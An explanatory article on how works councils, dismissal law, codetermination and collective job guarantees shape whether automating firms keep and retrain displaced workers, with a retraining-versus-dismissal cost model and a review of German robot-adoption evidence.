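# When automating firms keep and retrain the workers they displace: works councils, employment protection and codetermination

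## What can a firm do with workers whose tasks it automates, and which institutions limit the choice?

When a firm automates a task, it still employs the people who used to do it. In much of the world, the employer decides more or less alone what happens to them. In Germany, and in various forms in neighbouring countries, elected works councils, labour courts, unions and worker members of company boards also have some say.

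In 2021 Ingka Group, which owns most IKEA furniture stores, launched a chatbot named Billie to take routine questions off its call centres. By Ingka's own count, Billie resolved about 47% of the enquiries it received up to 2023, or 3.2 million, and saved nearly €13 million. By July 2026 the bot could assist 74% of the customers who used it, Fortune (2026) reported. Instead of laying off the call centre workers whose jobs the bot had partly taken over, Ingka trained them to handle harder queries or to sell interior design advice by phone and video. *IKEA bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy* (Cyprus Mail, June 2023) gives the company's figure of 8,500 workers retrained as design advisers. Asked in that story whether more AI would mean fewer staff, Ulrika Biesert, the group's people and culture manager, answered, "That's not what we're seeing right now," which falls well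 short of a promise to keep jobs. The retraining figure also doesn't show how many workers stayed in the new jobs or what they earned in them.

### The employer's options

Retraining was one of five things Ingka could have done, and firms often mix them.

An employer can dismiss the workers, which is fast but carries a dismissal cost: severance, notice pay, delay and the risk of losing in court. It can rely on attrition, which means it stops hiring and waits for people to quit or retire. Attrition costs little in a call centre where staff leave every year or two, but it can take a decade in an office where few people leave. Early retirement speeds it up for the oldest workers, provided that the firm, the state or the worker pays for the years before the pension starts. The employer can also keep people on in lesser jobs at lower pay, or train them for different work in the firm, as Ingka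 did.

Displacement here means that a machine or program takes over a worker's tasks, whether or not the worker stays employed. The distinction between losing tasks and losing a job matters most for incumbent workers, those already employed when the firm automates. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced manual switchboards with mechanical ones in more than half of the US network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) found that this eliminated most operators' jobs but did not lower the overall employment of later cohorts of young women, because other work grew in its place. Incumbent operators, however, were more likely to end up in lower-paid occupations or stop working altogether.

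Retention is also separate from retraining. A firm can keep a clerk without training her, by moving her to a job she already knows or by leaving her in a job with half its tasks gone. It can also pay for a course and dismiss her when it ends. A rule that makes firms train workers will not necessarily make them keep those workers, and the four institutions below differ a lot in whether they affect retention or retraining.

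### Works councils

A works council is a body that the employees of one workplace elect to deal with management. It is separate from a union, although union members often sit on it, and it cannot call a strike. Austria, Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Italy have versions of it, but German councils have unusually strong rights, and most of the research is about them.

Under the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), employees can elect a council in any establishment with at least five permanent employees entitled to vote, three of whom must be eligible to stand. Everyone aged 16 or over can vote except senior executives, and agency workers can vote if their assignment lasts more than three months. Councils serve four-year terms and range from one member in a workplace of up to 20 voters to 35 in one of 9,000.

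The employees have to start the process themselves, and most workplaces never do. Hohendanner and Kohaut (2025), in *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung*, report results from a large annual survey of German establishments. Councils are rare in small workplaces and normal in big ones, and collective agreements follow the same slope less steeply:

| Employees in the establishment | Has a council (%) | Has no collective agreement (%) |
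|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 2 | 79 |
| 10–20 | 6 | 71 |
| 21–50 | 15 | 64 |
| 51–100 | 32 | 57 |
| 101–200 | 49 | 52 |
| More than 200 | 74 | 34 |

*German establishments in 2024, public sector included. Source: Hohendanner and Kohaut.*

Only 7% of German establishments have a works council, but 43% of employees are covered because many of these establishments are large. In private workplaces with five or more staff, the share of employees with a council fell from 49% in 1996 to 37% in 2024. Coverage in office work varies by industry. Councils represent 69% of employees in finance and insurance, the same share as among makers of capital goods and consumer durables, but 38% in information and communication and 26% in business services.

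A works council's powers depend heavily on the subject of the decision. Suppose a German insurer with 300 employees plans to buy software that drafts replies to claims letters, and 50 claims clerks will lose most of their tasks.

The council has a right to be informed and consulted at the planning stage. The insurer must disclose its plans for new technical equipment and working methods (the Act now lists artificial intelligence among them) early enough to take the council's objections into account. The council can make counter-proposals for securing jobs, such as shorter hours, further training or a different investment plan. In a workplace of this size, the insurer must give written reasons if it rejects them. It may then go ahead, because the council has no general power to stop an employer from automating.

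The council has much more power over monitoring. If the software records how fast each clerk works, the insurer needs the council's agreement to introduce it. German labour courts have applied this rule to any device capable of monitoring, whatever its purpose. If the two sides cannot agree, the matter goes to a conciliation committee with an equal number of members from each side and an outside chair. The chair does not vote in the first round but breaks the tie in the second. The employer pays for the proceedings, and the committee's award binds both sides on matters of joint decision.

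Training falls under two rules. On further training in general, Lammers, Lukowski and Weis (2022), in *The relationship between works councils and firms' further training provision*, explain that a council can ask for a review of training needs, help choose participants and trainers, and call in the conciliation committee to mediate, though mediation can fail. The second rule applies when the employer's own measures change the work so much that employees' skills no longer suffice, as in the clerks' case. The council then shares the decision on training, and the committee can impose a programme, but the programme does not guarantee the clerks a job afterwards.

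A company with more than 20 voting employees needs the works council's consent to move a clerk to another department. The council may refuse only on listed grounds, for instance that the move harms the worker without an operational or personal reason, and it must refuse in writing within a week. The employer can then ask a labour court to override the refusal. The same procedure applies when the firm assigns the worker to a pay group, so it directly affects demotions. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) point out in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* that councils have no mandate to bargain over wages but can influence pay groups, which may matter a great deal when a machine takes over the skilled part of someone's job.

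If the change threatens substantial harm to much of the workforce, the insurer must also negotiate over a "reconciliation of interests", which covers whether and how the change goes ahead, and a social compensation plan, which sets payments for what workers lose. The committee can only mediate on the first, but an employer that skips the attempt to reach agreement owes compensation to the workers it dismisses. The committee can impose the compensation plan, within what the company can afford, and must deny payments to anyone who turns down a reasonable job elsewhere in the firm. If the insurer only cut staff, the committee could impose a compensation plan only if there were at least 45 dismissals, or 15% of the workforce. Departures by agreement count toward the 45 if the employer prompted them.

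The employer must consult the council before each dismissal, and a notice issued without that step is void. The council has a week to object, and two of the five permitted grounds are that the firm could keep the worker in another job or after a reasonable amount of retraining. The employer may give notice over the council's objection, but the objection allows a worker who sues to stay in the job, on unchanged terms, until the case ends. A court can release the employer from this duty if the suit looks hopeless, the objection is plainly unfounded or the cost is unreasonable. The council can therefore make a dismissal slow and expensive, but it can block one outright only if the employer has signed an agreement giving it that power, or if the worker belongs to the council and the employer wants to dismiss without notice. Findeisen and colleagues overstate the council's power under the statute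 when they describe it as a veto that only a labour court can overrule.

### Board-level codetermination

Large German companies have two boards. A management board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers and approves some major decisions. Board-level codetermination is employees' right to elect some of the supervisory board's members. These members hold a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000. The electorate is wider than the works council's because it includes senior executives, who count as employees in worker-participation.eu's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (2024), an English text of the law for companies with more than 2,000 employees.

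Worker members with half the seats have less than half the power, because the chair has a second vote if a vote ties twice, and the shareholders' side can ensure that the chair is one of its own. Worker members who are outvoted cannot take the dispute to a conciliation committee. They see investment plans early and help choose the executives who draw them up, but they do not review the dismissal of individual clerks. A 300-person insurer would have no worker members under these size rules.

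### Employment protection

Employment protection covers laws that make dismissal costly or slow and laws that limit temporary contracts. Individual workers hold these rights and can use them even in a workplace with no works council or union.

Germany's central statute is the Protection against Dismissal Act. It covers people who have worked for the employer for more than six months, though firms with ten or fewer employees are largely exempt. According to Taylor Wessing's *Dismissal law and termination procedure under German law* (2022), a dismissal is valid only if it is based on the worker's person, conduct or "compelling operational requirements". Automation falls under the last of these. German courts rarely question the decision to automate, but the employer must show that it has no other vacant post for which the worker is qualified. The worker can respond that reasonable retraining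 would have qualified them for one.

The employer also cannot freely choose whom to dismiss. Pinsent Masons' *Dismissal procedure in Germany* gives the example of a firm that must dismiss one of two secretaries. The firm has to choose the one whom losing the job would hurt less, judged by factors such as age, length of service and dependants, and dismissing the other would be invalid. Employers can exempt a few people whose skills they particularly need. Otherwise the rule tends to protect a long-serving clerk over a recent hire who already knows the new software. A worker has three weeks to sue over a dismissal. A worker who wins keeps the job, though many cases end in a severance payment.

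An insurer of this size that dismissed more than 25 people within 30 days would first have to notify the employment agency of the collective dismissal and consult the works council. The dismissals could not normally take effect for a month, but the agency could not forbid them.

These protections do much less for temporary workers, because a firm can let a fixed-term contract expire. German employers can use such contracts without giving a reason for up to two years, with at most three renewals. *Employment Protection Works*, a brief by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, lists the usual ways to narrow the gap, which are to restrict when firms may use fixed-term contracts, cap their length and renewals, or convert them automatically into permanent ones. TUAC is arguing a case, but it rightly distinguishes how strongly a country protects permanent staff from how far it lets firms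 avoid that protection. A firm that expects to automate has an interest in being able to avoid it.

### Collective agreements with job guarantees

The last institution is the collective agreement, a contract that a union signs either with an employers' association for a whole industry or with a single firm. *Collective Bargaining in Germany* (Bellmann, Dustmann and Fitzenberger, 2026) describes a system centred on industry agreements, which many firms not bound by them follow voluntarily. According to Hohendanner and Kohaut, industry agreements covered 41% of employees in 2024, down from 67% in 1996, and firm-level agreements covered another 8%. In information and communication, 86% of employees were covered by neither.

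Most collective agreements deal with pay and hours, but some include a job guarantee, a clause in which the employer gives up dismissals for operational reasons, usually for a fixed number of years and often in return for concessions from the workforce. The guarantee goes further than anything in the statutes above, because it rules out these dismissals and leaves the firm with the other four options. A worker dismissed in breach of it can go to the labour court. While the agreement lasts, the union may not strike over the matters it settles. Once it expires, the two sides can renegotiate the guarantee, and the union may strike over it again.

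### The United States

In the United States, an employer can generally dismiss a worker at any time for any reason that no statute forbids, including automation of the job. Federal law doesn't provide for works councils or worker seats on company boards. The remaining protections are union contracts, which can restrict layoffs or require training but cover only about 11% of workers, and a federal rule that larger employers give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. A non-union American insurer that automated the same 50 jobs might not owe its clerks even that notice, because a layoff of this size usually counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least a third of the site's workforce, and 50 out of 300 is a sixth.

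## When does retraining a displaced worker pay for the firm?

Suppose the German insurer and its American counterpart each automate most of a claims clerk's work, and each has an opening for someone to handle the disputed claims the software can't settle. Each can retrain the clerk for that job, or dismiss the clerk and hire someone who already knows it. If a firm only wants to keep its costs down, five numbers determine which it should choose.

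Dismissing the clerk costs F, the dismissal cost, and hiring a replacement costs H. Retraining costs T for the teaching and L for the output lost while the clerk learns, and it succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the firm has spent T + L for nothing and has to dismiss and hire anyway. So the first route costs F + H, and the second costs T + L plus a (1 − p) chance of paying F + H on top. Retraining is cheaper when

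T + L < p(F + H)

Suppose retraining a clerk costs €12,000 in teaching and €15,000 in lost output, a new hire costs €15,000, and retraining succeeds for seven clerks in ten. If dismissal costs €30,000, the expected saving from retraining is 0.7 × €45,000, or €31,500. That is more than the €27,000 spent on retraining, so the firm retrains the clerk. If dismissal costs €10,000, with the other figures unchanged, the expected saving falls to €17,500 and the firm dismisses the clerk. Retraining pays for the firm when dismissal costs more than about €23,600.

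### What the comparison takes for granted

It assumes that a suitable job exists. If the insurer has no vacancy, it doesn't need to hire anyone, and H drops out. A high F still gives it a reason to keep the clerk in a job with too little work, but no reason to train her, so strict dismissal law alone could lead firms to keep workers without retraining them.

If dismissal is too expensive, the firm can also keep paying the clerk until she chooses to leave and hire someone else for the new job in the meantime. F can therefore never exceed the cost of waiting for her to leave. Where staff turnover is high, that cost is low, and even a job guarantee might not lead the firm to retrain anyone.

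The other big assumption is that the retrained clerk and a new hire would have the same pay and output. Let d be the amount by which the retrained clerk, over all her years in the new job, costs more or produces less than the new hire would have. Retraining then pays when T + L < p(F + H − d). In the €30,000 case, it stops paying once d passes about €6,400. If the works council keeps the clerk in her old pay group, at €2,500 a year more than a newcomer, the advantage is gone in under three years. But a clerk who knows the firm's policies and customers may outperform a newcomer, which would make d negative. This assumption probably matters most, because d builds up for as long as the worker stays, while the other costs come once.

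The comparison also assumes that both people would stay equally long and that the new job lasts, which it won't if the firm soon automates that job too.

### Which term each institution moves

Retraining is more likely to pay when dismissal law makes it expensive to fire a worker or a tight labour market makes it expensive to hire a replacement. A works council can raise the cost of dismissals by objecting to them and dragging them out. It may also make retraining more likely to succeed if it steers training towards people who can use it or convinces them that a job will be waiting at the end. A public subsidy lowers the firm's costs for training and for the working time lost to it. Worker members of the company board don't directly change any of these costs, but they may change how managers weigh them.

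| Case (thousand euros) | T + L | p(F + H) | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 30 | 27 | 31.5 | Retrain |
| F = 10 | 27 | 17.5 | Dismiss and hire |
| F = 10, tight labour market doubles H to 30 | 27 | 28 | Retrain |
| F = 10, public subsidy of 10 | 17 | 17.5 | Retrain |
| F = 22 | 27 | 25.9 | Dismiss and hire |
| F = 10, p = 0.85 | 27 | 21.25 | Dismiss and hire |
| F = 22, p = 0.85 | 27 | 31.45 | Retrain |

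*An illustrative calculation. Unless the row gives another value, T = 12, L = 15, H = 15 and p = 0.7.*

The last three rows roughly represent the effect of a works council. Neither a moderate rise in F nor a better success rate is enough on its own to make retraining pay, but the two together are, because p multiplies everything the firm saves by keeping the clerk. With F at €10,000, retraining wouldn't pay even if it always succeeded, because the firm would spend €27,000 to avoid €25,000 in costs.

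The dismissal cost F and the hiring cost H add up, so a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. If scarce labour pushed H above about €38,600, the firm would retrain even if dismissal were free. Dismissal law and works councils should therefore change the most decisions when labour is plentiful. Findeisen and colleagues argue similarly that when German firms that adopt robots find recruiting hard, management wants to keep incumbent workers for its own reasons, so the works council has less to dispute.

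*The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training* (Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues, 2024) puts H, the cost of filling a skilled vacancy, at about a third of a year's salary in Germany and a quarter in Switzerland. The €15,000 in the example is a third of a €45,000 salary. Search, including advertising and interviews, accounts for only 21% of Swiss hiring costs in *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018). Another 53% comes from the newcomer's formal training and low initial output, and 26% from the time colleagues spend helping the newcomer learn the job.

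These estimates vary a good deal. Muehlemann's *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* estimates recruitment and adaptation costs at little more than eight weeks' wages, or €4,700. With H that low, the insurer would dismiss the clerk even if dismissal cost €30,000. The same study finds that total hiring costs rise by 1.3% for every 1% increase in the number of hires, so a firm that replaces 50 clerks at once would pay more per head than a firm that replaces one.

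Tightness raises H partly because firms become less choosy. Linckh, Muehlemann and Pfeifer find in *Beggars cannot be choosers* that when the labour market tightens by one standard deviation, firms hire people who are less able relative to their existing staff. These new hires need 10% longer to adapt and 12% more hours of informal training. Firms also seem to respond to higher hiring costs by training more. Aepli and colleagues use local tightness to isolate changes in hiring costs unrelated to how good an employer the firm is. They estimate that a 10% rise in those costs leads Swiss firms to offer about 14% more apprenticeships, with a considerably smaller effect in Germany. Apprentices are mostly school leavers on low pay, so this evidence supports the logic of the comparison but doesn't show how firms treat a 50-year-old clerk.

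### Who pays for new skills

So far the firm has paid for all the training. Becker (1962) explained in *Investment in Human Capital* why a firm in a competitive labour market often wouldn't pay for all of it.

Becker calls training general if it is useful in many firms. Suppose the insurer teaches the clerk accounting. Her output would rise by the same amount at any employer, so other employers will bid her wage up by that amount. The insurer has to match them or lose her, and either way it earns nothing on the course. It will offer the course only if she pays for it, which she does by accepting, while she learns, a wage below what she could produce if she were not training. The armed forces were an exception because they did not have to make a profit. Becker reports that well over 90% of US airline pilots had received much of their training there.

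Becker's competitive market has no dismissal or hiring costs, so F and H are both zero. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, and no firm retrains a displaced worker at its own expense.

Specific training, such as learning an insurer's own products and procedures, raises a worker's output more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Rivals won't pay a clerk for this knowledge, so the insurer can earn a return on it, but only while she stays. If she pays for the training herself, she loses her investment when the firm dismisses her. Becker concludes that the two sides will share the cost and the return, in proportions that depend on how likely each is to end the employment. Hiring costs are also a specific investment, because the firm loses them when the worker leaves.

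Firm-specific skills protect workers in a slump. The firm pays a clerk with such skills less than she produces, so her output can fall for a while before dismissal makes sense, and the firm won't want to lose its investment in her training over a temporary fall. If the fall is permanent and takes her output below her wage, the firm lets her go. Automating her main tasks causes a permanent fall, so the skills that kept her employed through recessions may not protect her much.

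The displaced worker still has whatever knowledge the machine did not replace. Becker cites the economist Alfred Marshall on the head clerk with "an acquaintance with men and things", whose departure might cost his firm several times his salary, though no rival would pay him half that salary. An insurer that replaces such people with outsiders has to rebuild that knowledge, which is partly why so much of H arises after the new person starts.

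Firms do pay for general training in practice. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, cite an estimate that each apprentice cost a large German firm more than DM 7,500 a year, net of what the apprentice produced. American temporary-work agencies taught typing and computer skills at their own expense. Acemoglu and Pischke attribute this to wage compression, meaning that pay rises less with skill than output does.

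Suppose that a course raises the clerk's output by €10,000 a year. If rivals would raise their offers by €10,000, the insurer gains nothing, as in Becker. If they would raise them by only €6,000 and the insurer simply matches them, it keeps €4,000 a year. It isn't enough that changing jobs is a nuisance. If moving costs every worker €5,000 whatever her skill, the firm makes the same €5,000 on trained and untrained workers alike and has no reason to train anyone. The gap between output and the outside wage has to grow with skill. In their notation, the firm keeps adding training until the cost of a little more equals

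(1 − β)(1 − q)(f′ − v′)

where f′ and v′ are the amounts by which that training raises output and the outside wage, β is the worker's share in bargaining, and q is the chance that the job ends anyway.

Several things can compress wages. Other employers may not be able to tell how good a trained worker is. A worker who quits may spend time unemployed, which costs a skilled worker more. Minimum wages and unions raise pay at the bottom. In the mid-1980s, according to the OECD figures that Acemoglu and Pischke use, an American at the 90th percentile of the wage distribution earned about 5.6 times as much as one at the 10th. In Germany the ratio was about 2.3. If a union fixes one wage for everybody, the firm keeps every euro of extra output and trains as much as is efficient.

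This reverses the usual view that wage floors discourage training, but it holds only under certain conditions. When firms compete for trainees by offering packages of pay and training, wage compression makes the firm pay a larger share of training costs but can still reduce the total amount of training. A reply, *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?*, accepts that compression makes firms more willing to pay for training but shows that they may pay even without compression. The studies of unions and training that Acemoglu and Pischke review have mixed results.

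Dismissal law can also encourage retraining in a second way, through the term q. Lechthaler, in *The Interaction of Firing Costs and Firm Training*, argues that firing costs reduce turnover, so firms have longer to earn back what they spend on training. Well-trained workers are then less likely to be fired, which makes the firing costs less of a burden. But firing costs also keep some workers at firms when both would do better apart.

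In the simple inequality, a tight labour market raises H and so favours retraining. But in one of Acemoglu and Pischke's models it reduces training, because a trained worker can find another job quickly and the firm has to pay her more. Both effects may operate at once. For a displaced worker who could fill an existing vacancy, the first looks stronger, because the firm would also have to pay an outsider the market wage. The Swiss apprenticeship result also points that way.

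### What a works council adds and what it takes

In *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, Freeman and Lazear (1995) explain why most firms wouldn't set up works councils voluntarily, even if the councils make retraining more likely to succeed.

In their model, a council's power affects both the joint surplus (what the firm and workers have to share beyond what each could get elsewhere) and the workers' share of it. Some power raises the surplus, but too much lowers it because managers lose control of decisions. The workers' share keeps rising with power. Suppose the surplus without a council is 100 and the firm keeps 90% of it. If a council raises the surplus to 110 but cuts the firm's share to 75%, the firm gets 82.5, which is 7.5 less than before, even though the surplus grew by 10. Left to itself, the firm will therefore choose a council that is too weak or none at all, and workers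 would choose one that is too strong for the same reason.

American firms tried voluntary councils in the 1920s. At their peak, these covered about 10% of workers in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Most firms dropped them over the following decade, and when business turned bad, many took back the councils' limited powers and cut pay and jobs unilaterally. In Germany, employees have a legal right to a council, so the firm cannot withdraw it. *Are the firm owners really worse off with a works council* summarises earlier German studies that link councils to higher efficiency and lower profits, which fits the model.

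Freeman and Lazear trace the extra surplus to several sources, all relevant to retraining. Workers who can't check management's claim that the firm is in trouble may refuse concessions and cause it to close. Council members who have seen the accounts can tell them whether the claim is true. Workers also know things that managers don't. Managers at one large company told their council how much money they had to save to keep an engineering site open and left the workers to find the savings. The workers succeeded with schemes that management had thought unworkable.

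Job security matters most for p. A clerk who expects to lose her job after the course has little reason to take it seriously, especially if it teaches skills that only this insurer uses. If she expects to stay, her future depends on the firm's, so learning its new procedures is worth the effort.

Consulting a works council delays decisions, which nearly every manager interviewed for Freeman and Lazear's research named as a major drawback. Freeman and Lazear compare the firm to a football team that can either huddle and run one play or skip the huddle and run two. If huddling raises the chance of scoring on a play from 29% to 50%, the team does very slightly better by huddling. Delay hurts the firm more when its competitors are moving fast.

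### Hold-up

Workers can also claim part of the return on an investment after the firm has made it. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is the basis of the standard argument that strong worker rights discourage investment. *Unions and investment in intangible capital* compares it to a tax on the returns to long-lived capital investments that the firm cannot easily reverse.

Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, worked out how large the "tax" is. Suppose a machine costs 100 and has a resale value of 20. Once the firm has bought it, the workers can threaten to stop work, and bargaining gives them a fifth of whatever the machine earns above its resale value. The firm now needs a return of 120 to break even. It will turn down a machine that returns 110, although the firm and workers could have shared the gain of 10 if they had been able to sign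 a binding agreement beforehand. If the firm could resell the machine for the full 100, it would need a return of only 100 to break even. Grout shows that shareholders earn less without a binding agreement. A union is also worse off without one if its power exceeds a certain level, while a weaker union is better off.

German works councils, which can't strike or bargain over pay scales, should cause less hold-up than a union. Freeman and Lazear argue that industry-wide pay agreements also leave less to fight over inside the firm. But managers described councils getting around these limits by giving way on matters such as holiday schedules in return for pay above the industry agreement. If the insurer needs its council's consent for monitoring software, the council can bargain with that consent too.

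Workers face hold-up too. A clerk who spends her evenings learning the insurer's new product line can't use that knowledge at another firm, and once she has it, the insurer can dismiss her or refuse her a raise. Job security reduces that risk. The same council could therefore make the firm more cautious about buying machines but workers more willing to learn to use them.

### Where the theories disagree about automation

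*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) describes mechanisms through which elected worker representation could increase or reduce automation. Adding dismissal costs brings the total to six.

| Mechanism | Expected automation | Incumbent workers | Where it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | Less | Fewer displaced | Equipment with little resale value |
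| Delay | Later, sometimes less | Displaced later | Fast-moving markets |
| Higher wages | More, unless output falls a lot | More dismissals | Pay set inside the firm |
| Inflexible employment | More | Machines take jobs that people would have filled | Volatile industries, strict dismissal law |
| Cooperation | More | Retention and retraining | Representatives with influence over training |
| Costly displacement | Less so-so automation | Retention or compensation | Plentiful labour |

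Dismissal costs work through two mechanisms that have opposite effects. In the worked example, displacing a clerk by the cheaper route costs the firm €25,000 when F is €10,000 and €40,500 when F is €30,000, so a system that saves €30,000 per clerk is worth buying only in the first case. Findeisen and colleagues argue that works councils make firms more selective about automation in this way. Firms drop "so-so" automation, which displaces many workers for little gain in productivity, and go ahead with better projects.

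*Labor Services At Will* (Presidente, 2017) models firms that can't easily dismiss workers. These firms have too many workers in bad years and too few in good ones, whereas they can switch robots off. The more business conditions vary, the more a firm will pay for that flexibility. If it can shift work between tasks fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2) and costs are stable (a standard deviation of 0.2 in logs), it will accept robots that are about 4% more expensive than workers, rising to 28% if the standard deviation is 0.5.

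Both arguments can be right because they concern different people. F makes it expensive for the insurer to displace the clerk it already employs, and it also discourages the insurer from hiring another. Strict dismissal law could therefore protect current workers and still lead the firm to automate jobs it would otherwise have hired people to do.

Comparing how many robots firms buy won't separate these explanations. If firms with and without councils buy the same number, councils may have no effect, or hold-up and cooperation may cancel out. Researchers also need to know what kind of equipment the firm bought, whether it trained its incumbent workers, and what happened to them, including those who left. If councils cause hold-up, they should reduce spending much more on machines that the firm can't resell than on machines that it rents. Higher productivity after automation would fit both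 cooperation and costly displacement, but only costly displacement implies that some marginal projects never went ahead.

Comparing tight and slack labor markets can help show how works councils affect retraining. If councils work mainly by raising F, their effect should fade when hiring is hard, because firms would keep most workers anyway. The effect should fade more slowly if councils mainly raise p, since a better chance of successful retraining is worth more when the alternative is an expensive hire.

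Any of these comparisons can mislead if firms with councils already differed from those without, and they probably did, because employees decide whether to elect a council. Belloc and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing Italian firms just above and just below a legal threshold, since employees can set up a representative body only in firms with more than 15 employees. Other employment rules also change near that size, so a jump at the threshold is evidence about representation only if the researchers have ruled out the effects of those rules.

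## Do works councils lead automating firms to keep and retrain workers?

In German workplaces that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, works councils probably led firms to keep more of their production workers. The evidence that councils also led firms to retrain more is weaker. Both findings come from Findeisen and colleagues, who know of no earlier study of how institutions like works councils change automation's effects on individual workers. Other researchers disagree about whether councils make firms use more or less new technology.

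### Following workers through a robot purchase

The study uses an annual survey of about 15,000 German establishments. Questions about robots in the 2019 survey identified 215 plants that had begun using them between 2015 and 2018. These new users were mostly small, with an average of 3.5 robots in 2018, compared with 44 in plants that already had robots in 2014. About 43% of the new users had a works council, and more than a quarter were outside manufacturing.

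Findeisen and colleagues linked the survey to social security records, which show when a worker leaves a plant, whether they find another job and what they earn. They looked only at production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at the plant for at least two years before it adopted robots, which excludes people hired to run the new machines. Production workers were broadly defined. Nearly half did simple manual jobs, but almost a fifth were technicians or engineers.

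The researchers then matched each worker with a similar one at a plant that never used robots. The two had to be of the same sex, both German or both foreign, both full-time or both part-time, and in the same broad occupation and industry. They also had to be close in pay, experience, plant size and how well the plant generally paid. Finally, either both plants had a works council or neither did. The sample had 17,721 workers at 718 plants, about half of whom worked at plants that adopted robots.

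The last matching condition matters because councils may reduce departures even in plants that don't automate. In an invented example, 10 in 100 workers leave council plants without robots over three years, and 6 in 100 leave council plants with robots. In plants without a council, 14 in 100 leave either way. A comparison of only the plants with robots would credit the council with reducing departures by 8 points (14 minus 6), but 4 of those points also appear in plants without robots (14 minus 10). Findeisen and colleagues instead work out how much robots change departures in each kind of plant and subtract one from the other. In this example, robots reduce departures by 4 points in plants with a council and by none in plants without one, so the difference is 4 points. Economists call this a triple difference, because it also compares each worker with the same worker before the robots arrived.

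### Who stayed

Across all plants, about 12% of workers had left after three years. Among plants with works councils, workers at those that adopted robots were an estimated 4 percentage points more likely to have stayed than matched workers at those that hadn't. Robot adoption brought no such increase at plants without a council. The effect is large compared with the 12% who left, and it amounts to about 15 extra days a year at the original plant for the average worker.

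Findeisen and colleagues also checked whether workers had a job anywhere. Three years after robots were introduced, the chance of being employed had fallen by about 1 percentage point for workers from plants without a council and hadn't changed for those from plants with one. Most workers who left therefore found other work, and councils mainly affected where people worked.

Older workers were the exception, because those who left their firm often didn't find a new job, while younger leavers usually did. Councils raised retention by about as much for workers aged 55 to 60 as for younger ones. Without a council, robots reduced older workers' chance of having any job by about 3 percentage points after three years. The triple-difference estimate of a council's benefit to older workers is 2 points in the long run, when only about 2.5% of them were out of work.

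Findeisen and colleagues rule out early retirement as an explanation because they count only jobs that carry social security contributions. But this measure may still include people who have in effect retired early. Some German firms let older staff work full time for a few years and then stay at home on reduced pay until they draw a pension. They remain formally employed and insured throughout, so the records could count them as kept after they have stopped working.

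The gain in retention also depended on how easily the plant could hire. Councils raised retention during automation only in the quarter of plants where hiring was easiest, as measured by vacancies per job seeker in the plant's area, weighted by the occupations it employs. Among the remaining plants, those that automated kept similar shares of their workers with or without a council.

The cost comparison in the previous section would predict this if councils work mainly by making dismissal expensive. But Findeisen and colleagues don't report a test of whether the slack and tight groups differ. They also infer a steady relationship because the effect is weaker in the slackest half of plants than in the slackest quarter. That doesn't follow, because the half includes the quarter, so the effect would be weaker in the half even if it were zero in all the other plants.

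### Pay

Workers who keep their jobs can still end up with lower pay. Findeisen and colleagues find no effect of councils on pay during automation among production workers as a whole. Among workers in routine manual jobs, however, those with councils earned about 3.5% more, relative to what they would otherwise have expected, than those without.

The difference came from pay cuts for routine workers at plants without a council, since their pay stayed roughly level at council plants. Robots had no overall effect on the pay of younger production workers or of those in non-routine jobs, whether or not the plant had a council. The pattern for older workers was similar but less precisely estimated. On the typical routine worker's wage of about €95 a day, 3.5% is roughly €1,200 a year.

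These estimates cover only workers who stayed at their plant. If the routine workers with the best alternatives left the non-council plants when their pay was cut, the estimates compare somewhat different groups, and it isn't obvious which way that would bias the result.

This protection makes retraining more expensive for the firm. In the earlier insurer example, an extra 3.5% on a €45,000 salary would take about four years to use up the €6,400 advantage of retraining the clerk. A council that protects pay can therefore undermine its own efforts to get people retrained.

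### What changed between versions

The findings shifted a little between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the first version, from June 2024, Findeisen and colleagues stressed that councils significantly reduced departures among workers whose tasks were replaceable. In the January 2025 version, the source of the figures above, retention rose equally for routine and non-routine workers. The later result gives less support to the idea that councils protect the workers whom robots displace, and is more consistent with something that affected the whole plant.

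In January 2025, Findeisen and colleagues reported only that works councils had no effect on pay across the entire workforce. Later that year, in a summary for EconPol Forum, they added that councils limit the earnings gains of non-production workers when firms introduce robots. The two results are compatible, because the average effect can be zero if smaller raises for non-production workers offset the protection for routine workers.

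### How far to trust the 4 points

These plants did not get works councils at random. The triple difference removes any fixed difference between plants with and without councils, as well as any effect councils have in plants that don't automate. But it can't remove differences in the circumstances in which plants automate. If plants with councils tend to buy robots when orders are growing, and plants without them tend to buy robots to cut costs, retention would rise more at the council plants even if the councils did nothing.

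Findeisen and colleagues test for some of this. Allowing large plants to follow a different path from small ones barely changes the result. When they also account for plants that invested in the same year in property, as a sign of expansion, or in information technology, the estimated effect builds up more slowly and ends up larger, though less precise. This is reassuring, but a plant can have plenty of orders without investing in property.

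Two other results make explanations of this kind hard to dismiss. First, non-routine workers gained just as much retention as routine workers, although robots mainly take over routine manual tasks. Second, the effect looks large for the number of robots. The matched workers at adopting plants had, on average, about 450 colleagues, roughly three-quarters of them in production. An effect of 4 percentage points among those production workers is about 14 people, at plants that mostly owned a handful of robots (though the larger ones probably owned more). The study doesn't observe whose tasks a robot took over. Some of the effect may reflect how well the plant was doing, or a promise to the whole workforce that nobody would lose a job. The pay result is better evidence of protection against displacement, because it does appear where robots should do the most harm.

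The margins of error are also a problem. A plant adopts robots as a whole, and other events there, such as a lost customer or a new manager, affect many of its workers at once. Findeisen and colleagues calculate their standard errors as if the matched pairs of workers were independent. This is a normal choice for matched samples, but the 17,721 workers come from 718 plants, so they provide far less information than the calculation assumes.

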